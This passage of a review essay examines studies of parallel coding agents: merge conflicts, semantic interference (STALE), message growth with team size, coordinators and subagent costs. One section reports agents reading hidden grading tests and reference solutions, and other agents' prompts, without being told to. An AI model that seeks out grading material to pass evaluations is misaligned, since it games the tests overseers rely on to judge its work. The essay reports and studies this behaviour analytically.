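In another experiment, the agents could run the scoring tests themselves. A single Opus 4.8 agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, while parallel agents solved 38%. Open-weight models averaged 96% and 32%, respectively.

The single agent could test its program against both requests, while each parallel agent had only the tests for its own request and ran them on its own copy of the code. Judging from the scores for the separate halves, both agents' changes passed their own tests in 98% of the tasks, so nearly all the failures happened when the changes were combined. Even without the tests, both halves worked separately in 62% of tasks, but the combined program worked in only 16%.

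To prevent these failures, someone would have had to run both sets of tests on the combined program while at least one agent was still available to fix it.

### How the agents misused the channel

Both Opus 4.8 agents sent messages in 94% of runs, and most agents sent one before they started editing. They usually discussed the right part of the program, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of contradictory runs and 74% of complementary ones.

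But agents often read the messages too late. They mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

Agreeing on a design often wasn't enough either. Of the contradictory runs with a concrete agreement, 61% still had a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function, with small differences in variable names or quotation marks that Git couldn't merge. In other runs, each agent left the merge to the other, or both avoided the contested code so that nobody changed it. An agreement about what the code should do therefore also needs to specify who will write it. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents mostly agreed on where to edit and neglected what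 the code should do.

Late reading may be the easier problem to fix. In *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a background program showed each agent new messages between its steps, so the agent didn't have to stop and check. This raised the success rate by 10.5 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with teams that had to stop work to listen. However, the agents were answering questions about code and weren't allowed to edit it, so they had no changes to merge. Faster delivery might help ParallACT agents reach agreements earlier, but it wouldn't stop two agents from both writing the function they had agreed on.

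### Edit history and overwriting

An agent that takes over a program can undo the previous agent's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs in contradictory tasks and 5% in complementary ones. After an overwrite, the first agent's request was satisfied in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise.

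Letting agents see who had made earlier edits and why doubled overwriting, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The researchers had expected this history to help agents preserve more of each other's work. In runs with four turns, agents with the history also more often restored their own code after the other agent had removed it (39% of runs, compared with 15% without the history). The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request and treated them as a failed attempt at it. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and extended it.

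The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They told the second agent that another agent had already worked in the repository and that it should "continue from that state", but not that the other agent had a different request. The history might help if it came with a note saying that somebody else had asked for those changes and still needed them. The researchers didn't test this.

A record of another agent's work does help when both agents have the same task. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted agents partway through 75 programming tasks and had a second agent finish the work. Giving the second agent a record of the first agent's work reduced the median number of steps it needed by 20% to 59%. The full log also raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points.

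Agents can also trust other people's edits too much. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted incorrect edits while agents were working and told the agents that the user had made them. Among failed runs on tasks the model had previously solved, 63% still contained the incorrect behaviour. For Opus 4.8 the figure was 17%, but in another 38% it had replaced the edit with something else that was wrong. Challenging unfamiliar code helps when the code is wrong but does harm when the code serves somebody else's request, and an agent may not be able to tell which from the code alone.

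The doubling of overwriting in ParallACT had a modest effect on success. With history, success on contradictory hand-offs fell from 54% to 50% for Opus 4.8, which could be chance, and from 60% to 53% for the open-weight models. The overwriting measure counts deleted lines, so it can include rewrites that don't change what a function does.

### Do hand-offs scale?

Mediratta and colleagues argue that hand-offs are impractical for large groups, because with 100 agents each would have to wait for the other 99. Lin describes a similar problem at Cursor, the coding tool company, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Agents there claimed tasks through a shared file, using locks to keep two agents from taking the same one. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

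But agents need to wait only for work that affects their own. If requests shared files as rarely as simultaneous pull requests on GitHub do, each of 100 requests would share a file with only about seven others. However, two requests can also depend on each other without sharing a file.

Agents can also work in parallel and take turns only when they merge. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues) reports that Uber's merge queue handles thousands of changes a day this way. But small changes at Uber got stuck behind larger ones that conflicted with them, according to *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Cursor's later system had hundreds of agents adding code to one branch, and Lin reports few conflicts, which the agents could resolve themselves. Those agents shared a goal and took their tasks from planners, however, so this doesn't show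 that the system would work for people with separate requests.

When a queue rejects a change because it conflicts with one that has already merged, the second agent can update its copy and repair its work, so the hand-off happens only when it's needed. ParallACT didn't test this, because neither parallel agent got another turn after the merge. Its most capable merging method, a language model with only half a billion parameters, still raised the success of unaware open-weight agents on contradictory tasks from 9% with Git to 19%. A stronger agent that could read both requests would probably repair many more of the failures.

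The claim that hand-offs don't scale is therefore convincing if every agent has to wait before starting work, but much weaker if agents take turns only when merging.

### Pairs and model-written tasks

ParallACT tested only pairs of agents, so it can't show how quickly these problems grow in larger groups. Its tasks were chosen because they need coordination, so the failure rates don't indicate how often separate requests clash in ordinary projects.

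People wrote 27 of the 155 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 128, all reviewed by people. The gap between single and parallel agents doesn't seem to come from the model-written tasks, because it also appears on those written by people. On the 12 contradictory tasks written by people, unaware Opus 4.8 agents solved none, while a single agent solved 67%. On the 38 written by the model, unaware agents solved 21% and a single agent solved 61%. But in every task, the second request was designed to interact with the first, and real colleagues' requests may overlap in different ways.

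## STALE: changes that pass alone and fail together

In ParallACT's contradictory tasks, Git usually reported the conflict between two agents' changes. Failures in the complementary tasks were harder to notice, and Mediratta and colleagues found that in 53% of them, the changes merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's parameters or the form of the data. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduced STALE, a benchmark for such failures. When the researchers deliberately changed a function that an agent was relying on, the combined code failed in 97% of runs. In pairs of tasks from real pull requests, it failed in one of 834 runs.

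### A cache that the other agent doesn't know about

The paper's opening example is a service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A makes it faster by adding a cache, which saves a copy of each price the program has already read. Agent B adds a function that changes many prices at once. The merged code looks roughly like this:

```
saved = {}

def get_price(item):              # agent A: save prices after reading
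    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = database[item]
    return saved[item]

def update_price(item, price):    # agent A: delete the saved copy
    database[item] = price
    saved.pop(item, None)

def bulk_update(prices):          # agent B: new function
    database.update(prices)
```

Suppose a customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the program saves that price. B's function then lowers the price to 80 in the database but doesn't update the saved copy, so the next lookup still returns 100.

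After Agent A's change, every price update must also delete the saved copy. A did this in `update_price`, but B started from the old code and couldn't have known to do it. Each change works alone, and Git reports no conflict because the edits are in different places. The program doesn't crash, so it could keep showing old prices for a long time.

### Counting failures that only the combination causes

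STALE's measure is the number of tests that pass with A's change alone, pass with B's change alone and fail with both. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in these three conditions, the measure is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

which is the number of tests in F_AB that are in neither F_A nor F_B. This is a practical substitute for the formal definition of interference by Horwitz, Prins and Reps.

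Xia and colleagues run the same tests in all three conditions. They also merge the exact changes they tested individually, so random variation between agent runs can't affect the comparison. A pair counts only if each change passes the tests for its own task.

A single mistake can make many tests fail. In one run from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent called another agent's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third agent fixed the module. STALE therefore also records whether a run had any such failure.

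### Deliberate changes to shared functions

In the first set of experiments, the researchers added four small helper functions to Django, a Python framework for building websites. An agent wrote code that called all four, while a script changed up to four of them. Each change either renamed a helper, gave it a new required argument or changed its return type.

For renames and new arguments, the number of failures always equalled the number of helpers the script had changed. This is unsurprising, because the agent had to call the helpers and knew only their old form. It doesn't predict how failures would grow in tasks that agents could solve in several ways. Agents that saw the finished change before starting had no failures of these two kinds, but they still averaged 0.13 failures per run with changed return types.

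The second set used 12 helpers that already existed in Django. Each helper was given the three kinds of change, which made 36 tasks, and GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then called this helper. The script renamed the helper, so the merged program crashed when the new function called the old name. The merged code failed in 105 of the 108 runs (97%), including at least one run for every helper.

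The researchers chose the helper, told the agent to use it and broke it every time, so the 97% doesn't estimate how often parallel agents fail in real projects. There, this failure requires one agent to start using a function just as another makes an incompatible change to it. The result does show that GPT-5.5 rarely wrote code that could keep working after such a change.

These failures are also easier to find than the stale price. Xia and colleagues call them all semantic, but many are build conflicts, which a static checker could report. None of the three kinds of scripted change creates a hidden rule like the one in the cache example.

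### An ideal message

The researchers then repeated the experiments with a message telling the agent what the script had changed, such as a helper's new name. With the four added helpers, failures fell from an average of 2.50 per run to 0.04. With the existing Django helpers, 89 of 108 runs succeeded (82%).

All 36 runs with changed return types succeeded. When the change added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict with the script's edit. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, implying that about 12 of the 19 failures were textual conflicts, which Git would at least have reported.

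Messages between working agents would probably help less. The researchers generated their messages from the same script that changed the code, so each one was complete, accurate and available before the agent wrote anything. A working agent would have to realise that its change affected another agent's work and describe it while the code might still change. The other agent would then have to read the message in time, and in ParallACT, recipients read less than a quarter of messages before their first edit.

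The message would also be harder to get right. A program can detect a renamed function by comparing two versions of the code, but to prevent the stale price, agent A would have to explain that any new code that changes prices must also delete the saved copies. STALE didn't test such messages.

### One failure in 834 runs

To look for interference in real work, Xia and colleagues collected 685 merged Django pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that edited a common source file. They kept 417 pairs in which both human-written changes worked from the same starting version and merged cleanly, and each pull request came with tests that failed without its change and passed with it. Agents then did the two tasks in each pair separately, without seeing these tests.

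Faulty grading made interference look much more common in the first results. The researchers tested each change alone on only its own task's tests, but tested the merged code on both sets. If B's change broke something that only A's tests checked, the failure first appeared after the merge, even though B's change was faulty by itself. Some agents had also edited the test files, so the tests weren't always the same.

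The researchers discarded the agents' edits to test files and ran both sets of tests in every condition. Only one of the 834 runs still showed interference, and only in one test. There was no interference in 72 GPT-5.5 runs on the most closely connected pairs.

However, the correction may also have removed real interference. A test for a new feature fails on any version without that feature, so each agent's new tests will usually fail when only the other agent's change is applied. The formula excludes all of these tests, whether or not they pass after the merge.

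In the price example, a test could look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the price again. It would pass with B's change alone and fail on the merged code. But it would also fail with A's change alone, where `bulk_update` doesn't exist, so the formula would not count it. If B had rewritten an existing price import instead of adding `bulk_update`, the test could pass on both separate versions, and the formula could detect the fault.

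The 97% must come from a looser rule than the published formula, since a test of the new phone-number function can't pass on a version that contains only the renamed helper. For those tasks, Xia and colleagues counted a run if the agent's code passed alone and failed after the merge. If they applied the formula literally to the pull requests, the two results measure different things, and the definition itself partly explains the low count for pull requests. They don't discuss this problem, but their code is public, so others could check how they applied the formula.

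The looser rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can attribute a fault in one change to the combination. The true number of affected runs may lie between one and the first procedure's count, which the paper doesn't report. It also doesn't report how many of the 834 runs were eligible. If each task had an independent 50% chance of being solved, both changes would have passed their own tests in only about 200 runs.

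### Rare conflicts or conflicts that people had already removed?

The Django result may mean that semantic conflicts are rare. Two changes can edit the same file without depending on each other, and many changes that affect shared code are compatible. In one pair, one pull request changed the parameters of a method that the other called, but the two still worked together because the first change was purely additive.

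Xia and colleagues favour another explanation, that development and review had already made the changes compatible. The author of a later pull request may start from code that includes the earlier one and adapt to it. The human-written changes in the pairs they examined did pass all the tests when combined. Their selection also removed some closely connected pairs. In one batch, about 36% of the candidates failed because of textual conflicts. Another third failed the check on the starting version, sometimes because that version already contained part of a solution.

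But the agents wrote new code that nobody had reviewed. Review could have affected their results only through the task descriptions and tests. For example, if a reviewer had persuaded a developer to keep an old function name working, the agent's task would not have called for a breaking rename. The agent could still have introduced a hidden rule of its own.

Evidence from Uber also suggests that review doesn't remove all such conflicts, since they occurred among changes that reviewers had already approved. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues counted a real conflict when the earlier changes worked together and a new change worked alone, but combining them all broke the build or its tests. Two simultaneous changes to the same logical part of the program had a 5% chance of a real conflict, and 16 had a 40% chance. In one incident, hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests made Uber's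 app much slower when combined. Unlike many of the developers who wrote successive Django pull requests, Uber's developers were working at the same time and may not have had each other's changes. This supports the idea that the Django history looks clean partly because later developers had adapted their work to earlier changes.

The best estimate for ordinary merges between human programmers comes from *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024). The study examined about 6,000 merges from 1,120 Java projects, all with passing tests on both branches, and ran each test up to five times to reduce random failures. Git merged 2,748 correctly and 157 incorrectly, meaning the merged code failed to build or failed its tests, so about 5% of the merges Git carried out were wrong. This is lower than the 9% in Brun and colleagues' study and the third in Kasi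 and Sarma's, which also counted tests that had been failing before the merge. The 5% figure is probably an underestimate, because the tests ran only 53% of the code on average in a sample of 100 projects.

There is no usable comparable estimate for agents. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) reports semantic conflicts in 5% to 10% of runs in which agents edited one document together, based on a manual review of 60 runs. But the same paper gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average less than 20%.

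### Data from before review

To find out how common these conflicts are, researchers need each agent's original change from before anyone reviewed or repaired it, along with the shared starting version and the intermediate states of the code. If unreviewed changes often fail together and the reviewed versions don't, people must be removing the conflicts. If unreviewed changes rarely fail together, the conflicts really are rare.

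*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing collection, assembled from public projects on GitHub. It covers 635,886 agent sessions between May 2025 and September 2026, including failed sessions and those with unmerged pull requests. It doesn't include the commits, but the logs record the agents' edits and Git commands. Researchers could look for sessions that overlapped in the same project, reconstruct both changes and test them together. Reconstruction may be difficult, and the results might not apply to other agents because nearly all the sessions come from GitHub Copilot.

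They would also need tests that cover the combination. Unlike STALE's tasks, most of these sessions have no hidden tests for both changes. Automatically generated tests would help only partly. In *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023), a tool that generates them found 9 of 28 known semantic conflicts between human programmers' changes. If it missed a similar share of agents' conflicts, the true number would be about three times what it found.

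## Messages, files and team size in 1,902 agent runs

CooperBench and ParallACT mostly tested pairs of agents, so they provide little evidence of how coordination changes as a team grows. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded 1,902 runs by teams of 1 to 16 agents on small Python tasks. The number of messages grew almost with the square of the team size at first, then stopped growing in the largest teams. On one task, every team of eight failed because of a rounding rule that the agents had discussed but never settled.

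All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The researchers represented each run as a network of agents and files. Each message links two agents, and each file read or write links an agent to a file. Every link has a time, a size and a record of token use, so the researchers could compare what agents told each other with what they passed through files. The network leaves out files that agents opened with shell commands.

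### Dividing a specification and dividing a chain of steps

In the first task, the team wrote one function that processed shop orders. The researchers split its specification into four parts: the inputs and outputs, the rules for valid orders, the discounts and the sorting order. No agent had the whole specification or knew who held which part. In some runs, two agents had contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. The tests enforced one of the rules, and the agents didn't know which.

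The second task is a chain of four steps that summarises transactions. Each agent owns one or more consecutive steps and knows their required inputs and outputs. It also knows the name of the step just before its own, but nothing about the others. The team has to agree on how the steps fit together and who will write the file that runs them in order.

The researchers varied the team size (1, 2, 4 or 8 agents), whether agents could coordinate through shared files, and whether one agent had the title of coordinator. They ran most configurations ten times and graded each finished program with hidden tests.

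The divided specification has four parts, which is too few for a team of eight. The four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. The researchers therefore added chains of 8 and 16 steps so that every agent in a larger team had something to do.

### How messages grow with the team

On the four-step chain, the number of messages grew as team size to the power 1.92, so doubling the team multiplied the messages by about 3.8. On the divided specification, one set of runs averaged 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight.

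Even this growth is slower than the growth in pairs that Brooks described. Between two and eight agents, the number of pairs rises from 1 to 28, while an exponent of 1.92 implies about 14 times as many messages, so the average pair in the larger team exchanged about half as many messages. Idle agents may also have inflated the exponent. On the eight-step chain, where every agent had work, messages grew with an exponent of 1.82 from two to four agents but only 0.72 from four to eight, although this slowdown could be due to chance.

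Destefanis and Aste attribute most of the growth to introductions, meaning the first message from one agent to another. In one set of runs on the divided specification, 90% of the pairs that ever made contact did so in the first fifth of the messaging period. If every agent contacts every other once, the number of introductions grows roughly with the square of the team size, even if each agent later talks to only a few others.

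This explanation fits the chain better than the divided specification. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with three of its seven teammates on the chain and with 5.5 on the divided specification, where most pairs therefore kept talking after the introduction. The early messages may also have been more useful than "introductions" suggests, since an agent that doesn't know who has the discount rule has to ask the others.

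On the longest chain, the growth stopped. Teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. Every agent in the largest team owned one step, so the messages didn't level off because the work had run out. Instead, agents switched to broadcasts, which go to the whole team:

| Per run | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one agent | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcasts | 12.3 | 34.0 |
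| Copies delivered, if each broadcast reaches everyone else | 121 | 522 |

Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams does not increase messaging. But they count a broadcast as one message no matter how many agents receive it. The last row of the table, calculated from the other two, shows that the number of copies would have more than quadrupled when the team doubled. The agents may not have read every copy, but a team can do much more reading even if it sends the same number of messages.

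### Messages or shared files

An agent can share the discount rule with seven teammates by sending seven messages or by writing one file that all seven can read. On the divided specification, requiring teams to coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with letting teams choose. Requiring files doesn't seem to have reduced success. When teams of eight had contradictory rules, 27 of 30 runs succeeded when files were required and 26 of 30 when they were optional.

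On the four-step chain, the same requirement raised output tokens by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. Agents already passed work through files, since each step read the previous step's output, so the requirement only added more files. With sixteen agents on the longest chain, the requirement raised output from 333,000 to 578,000 tokens per run, and every run succeeded with and without it.

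Files did worse than direct messages in a benchmark with a different kind of task. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents, all of which had to find the correct answer. All three models had a lower success rate with shared files, although the difference was small for one of them. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three, succeeded 31.5% of the time with files and 38.9% with direct messages. Agents passed on about as much information through files as through broadcasts, so Liu and colleagues think the agents had trouble reasoning about the shared information.

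When agents need each other's code, a shared repository seems to help much more than messages. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs that could only send messages completed 13 of 50 tasks, while pairs that also shared a Git repository completed 28. A single agent completed 24.

Destefanis and Aste recommend making files compulsory only for teams that would otherwise rely heavily on messages. This seems sensible when several agents need the same facts, but a question for one agent is still easier to send as a message.

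### A coordinator in name only

In some teams, the researchers told only one agent that it was the coordinator. Messages did not concentrate around this agent. The researchers had expected a coordinator to help most when two agents had contradictory rules, because somebody had to choose between the rules. With four agents and optional files, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and teams without one in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

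With eight agents and no shared files, all 20 runs without a coordinator succeeded, compared with 6 of 10 with one. But when the researchers later repeated this test with more runs, 20 of 30 succeeded without a coordinator and 21 of 32 with one.

These results show only the effect of a job title, because the coordinator could not assign work or control what the others merged. Assigning the work can make a large difference. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. The median team worked at 1.36 times the speed of a single agent when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but at 0.88 times when the agents chose their own. Teams that chose their own tasks also had a median of 19 failed tests during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. An orchestrator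 might not do as well as the researchers, who knew in advance which tasks depended on which.

### The rounding rule that nobody owned

The eight-step chain calculates invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, in which each agent owned one step, failed all ten. Every failure came from the boundary between step 7, which calculates the tax, and step 8, which formats the invoice.

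The problem was whether to round amounts at each step or once at the end. Suppose an invoice has a subtotal of 10.004 and tax of 1.004. Rounding each amount first gives a total of 11.00, while adding them and then rounding gives 11.01. The tests required exact results, so a one-cent difference caused a failure.

The specification required the owner of step 7 to pass on the tax unrounded and the owner of step 8 to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and saw both instructions, but in the teams of eight, each owner saw only one. All ten of these teams discussed rounding, and they sent more messages than the teams of four, but none agreed on a rule.

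Two agents that followed their instructions exactly should have produced steps that fit together. Destefanis and Aste describe each step as correct by itself but don't explain exactly how the mismatch entered the code. Perhaps one agent departed from its instructions because of the discussion, or filled in a detail that its half of the specification left open.

The combined program ran without crashing, so this was a semantic conflict. It supports the prediction that failures will concentrate at interfaces that nobody is responsible for, but the evidence comes from only one interface, tested ten times. On the sixteen-step chain, sixteen agents also owned one step each, and all 30 runs succeeded despite the 15 boundaries between owners. Dividing ownership therefore doesn't usually cause a failure by itself, but it becomes risky when two owners need a common rule and neither has all of it.

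### The search for hidden tests

After the main experiment, the researchers discovered that agents had been reading the hidden tests. The tests and a reference solution were in folders near the agents' own, and nothing blocked access to them. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. No prompt had told them to look for these files or to avoid them, and the agents openly reported what they had found.

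The researchers ran 244 more teams of eight on the divided specification. They moved the real files and left placeholders with the same names. At least one agent opened the fake test file in 80% of these runs, and at least one opened what looked like another agent's prompt in 66%.

Destefanis and Aste call this an unprompted tendency to seek out grading material. But the agents were missing most of the specification, and programmers normally read tests to learn what code should do, so the agents may have been trying to find out what to build. The 80% is also the share of teams in which at least one agent looked. If each agent in a team of eight independently had an 18% chance of looking, the team rate would be about 80%.

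Access to the tests may have raised the original scores, because an agent that reads them can learn which of the contradictory rules is correct. Among teams of eight with contradictory rules and no coordinator, 56 of 60 (93%) succeeded in the original runs and 69 of 91 (76%) in the sealed runs. The success rate for teams with a coordinator barely changed, from 23 of 30 (77%) to 69 of 93 (74%), so access to the tests may not explain the whole drop.

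The sealed runs confirmed that naming a coordinator doesn't help and that compulsory files replace most messages. They didn't include the chains or other team sizes, so they didn't test the growth in messages or the rounding failure. However, the researchers report that their main findings hold without the original runs in which an agent read such files.

### Different results from identical configurations

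The researchers collected two sets of runs without a coordinator, using the same prompts and model. On the four-step chain, the exponents for message growth were nearly the same, at 1.92 and 1.93. On the divided specification, they were 1.76 and 2.44, and the number of messages differed significantly in 13 of 27 configurations. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other.

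The chain largely determines who needs to talk to whom, while the divided specification lets teams organise themselves in many ways. This may explain why only the divided specification gave such unstable results. Success rates also have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for any set of ten runs. A company that tries a team of agents once, or even ten times in one afternoon, could misjudge how much the team will communicate.

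### The lowest number of tokens per agent

Wu and colleagues found that the number of tokens per agent is lowest with about eight agents. They calculated this number by dividing the team's total tokens by its size, so it falls whenever the total grows more slowly than the team, and it doesn't by itself show how large a team should be.

Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning, 10,000 for each agent's work and n² thousand for communication among n agents:

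| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 16 | 480,000 | 30,000 |

Eight agents use the fewest tokens per agent because the tokens used for planning are divided among more agents, but together they use nearly three times as many as one agent. It is plausible that planning used a fixed number of tokens in the real experiment too, because the workflow included set roles such as a product manager and an architect. The average doesn't show whether a larger team works faster or builds a better program.

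In Wu and colleagues' Surgical Team Model, named after an idea of Brooks's, specialists work through a coordinator. With sixteen agents, this requires about 15 links instead of the 120 needed to connect every pair. On five web applications, the system completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. It used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long.

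The separate comparison with Claude Code found similar token use, but one of its five results lists 1,070 working lines of code from 1,174 tokens, which is implausibly few tokens for that much code. Wu and colleagues never varied the size of their surgical team, so the claim that the team scales well is based on the number of links in the design.

### How well Brooks's prediction holds

Brooks was partly right about agents, whose communication usually grows faster than the team but doesn't have to involve every pair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) similarly reports that as organisations of agents got larger, public communication grew more than proportionally and code output less than proportionally. On the sixteen-step chain, by contrast, the average agent had repeated one-to-one contact with only 0.28 of its 15 colleagues, and the teams still succeeded.

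Brooks's point about tasks that can't be divided has stronger support. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the greatest possible speedup from n workers when a share p of the work can be done in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that agents' speedups were larger on more parallel work when the researchers assigned the tasks. On the mostly sequential tasks, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

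The evidence is mixed on whether extra agents make the result worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on real programming problems. Single agents solved 52% and the teams between 44% and 51%. However, every team had the same total token budget as the single agent, so each member had fewer tokens. In practice, users who start more agents often pay for more tokens.

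In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), larger teams did better. With at most 2 Claude Sonnet 4.6 engineers, 7 of 16 Python libraries passed at least 99% of their tests, compared with 8 libraries with at most 4 engineers and 10 with at most 8. The system didn't have to use every engineer it was allowed, and it always gave the simplest libraries only two. Extra agents may therefore do less harm when a system can leave them unused.

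Two agents could often finish the small tasks in Destefanis and Aste's study, so these tasks are better for measuring the drawbacks of a large team than its benefits. None of these experiments added agents to a project that was already late, so Brooks's law itself is still untested for agents.

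## Parallel agents building whole programs

CooperBench and ParallACT used tasks that one agent could finish alone, so a second agent had little to add. A whole program has much more work to divide. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* compared a single agent with a main agent that could start subagents. The subagents improved the programs slightly but roughly tripled the cost. Companies have used teams of 16 to 1,000 agents to build a C compiler, a web browser and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Those projects were far larger, but they weren't controlled comparisons.

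### One agent compared with a main agent and subagents

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, plus its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. In NL2Repo, it gets only a written specification of a Python library. The agent can't see the tests used to grade its work, so it has to decide for itself when it has finished.

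In one setup, a single agent did the task in Codex. In the other, the main agent could start up to 20 subagents at a time, which worked in the same directory and reported back to it. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed:

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Gain in points | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
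| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 |

All four gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. When the researchers repeated the comparison, a different setup scored higher on 10 of the 30 tasks. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol comes from one task, on which the lone agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

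At equal cost, a single agent did as well as a team or better. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 67.6% and the team averaged 0%, because the team didn't yet have a working program. This overstates the single agent's advantage, since nobody had asked the team to finish for $3. The finished programs are a fairer comparison. The single agent's programs averaged 76.2% and cost $5.69, while the team's averaged 77.4% and cost $18.32. Teams that used a cheaper model for the subagents scored about 2 points below a single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

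The teams also saved little time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they took as long as a single agent on ProgramBench (40 minutes) and finished NL2Repo tasks in 19 minutes, compared with 27 for a single agent.

These results are limited evidence about parallel programming because most subagents wrote no code. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two wrote any part of the program. The others mostly ran the original program and reported how it behaved, so they had few opportunities to conflict. Newer models also give subagents code to write. On four hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final code.

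### Self-checking

Among the hard ProgramBench tasks in the study, subagents helped GPT-5.6 Sol most on atlas, which involves rebuilding a tool for managing database schemas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests, and a team passed 77%. But a single agent passed 75% when its prompt included one extra instruction, which was to try all of the original program's commands and options before writing any code and to check the recorded behaviour before finishing. An average run cost $2.20 without the instruction, $3.80 with it and $31 with subagents. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

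Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help partly by doing checks that a single agent skips. They read 17 single-agent runs by hand and found that every one ended soon after the agent's own checks passed. These checks could be very narrow. On skeema, another database tool, the agent never tested its program against a working database.

Atlas is an extreme case, however. Across 16 hard tasks, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for subagents, but the median gains were 1.3 and 4.9. On a typical hard task, the instruction recovered much less of the gain from subagents than it did on atlas. It made little difference to the two newer models and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program. NL2Repo has no original program to try out, so the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. Its scores fell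 on all four tasks they tried.

The study also reports that the gain from subagents on hard tasks shrinks as models improve, from an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The decline depends heavily on which tasks are included. On the ten hard tasks that the researchers drew at random, the median gain rose from 2.0 points to 8.4. Most of the decline comes from the six hard tasks they added later, where the average gain fell from about 15 points to 3. Most of the rest comes from quinn, a networking program, where one subagent's mistake left the GPT-6.1 Sol team 28 points behind a single agent. On the other nine randomly drawn tasks, the average gain rose. It's too early to conclude that better models make subagents unnecessary.

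### Fresh context and modularity

To see what else subagents contribute, Lyu and colleagues kept both setups working after they would normally have stopped. They also told the main agent to give each subagent its own module, so these teams did write code in parallel. The GPT-5.6 Sol runs ended as follows:

| Task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| delta, which displays differences between files | 75.2% (20 hours, $260) | 91.5% (8.5 hours, $1,201) |
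| lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets | 77.1% (18 hours, $435) | 77.7% (4 hours, $269) |
| solar, a compiler | 66.4% (8 hours, $128) | 46.0% (4 hours, $73) |

On delta, the team was ahead even when it had spent only $260, with 84.0%.

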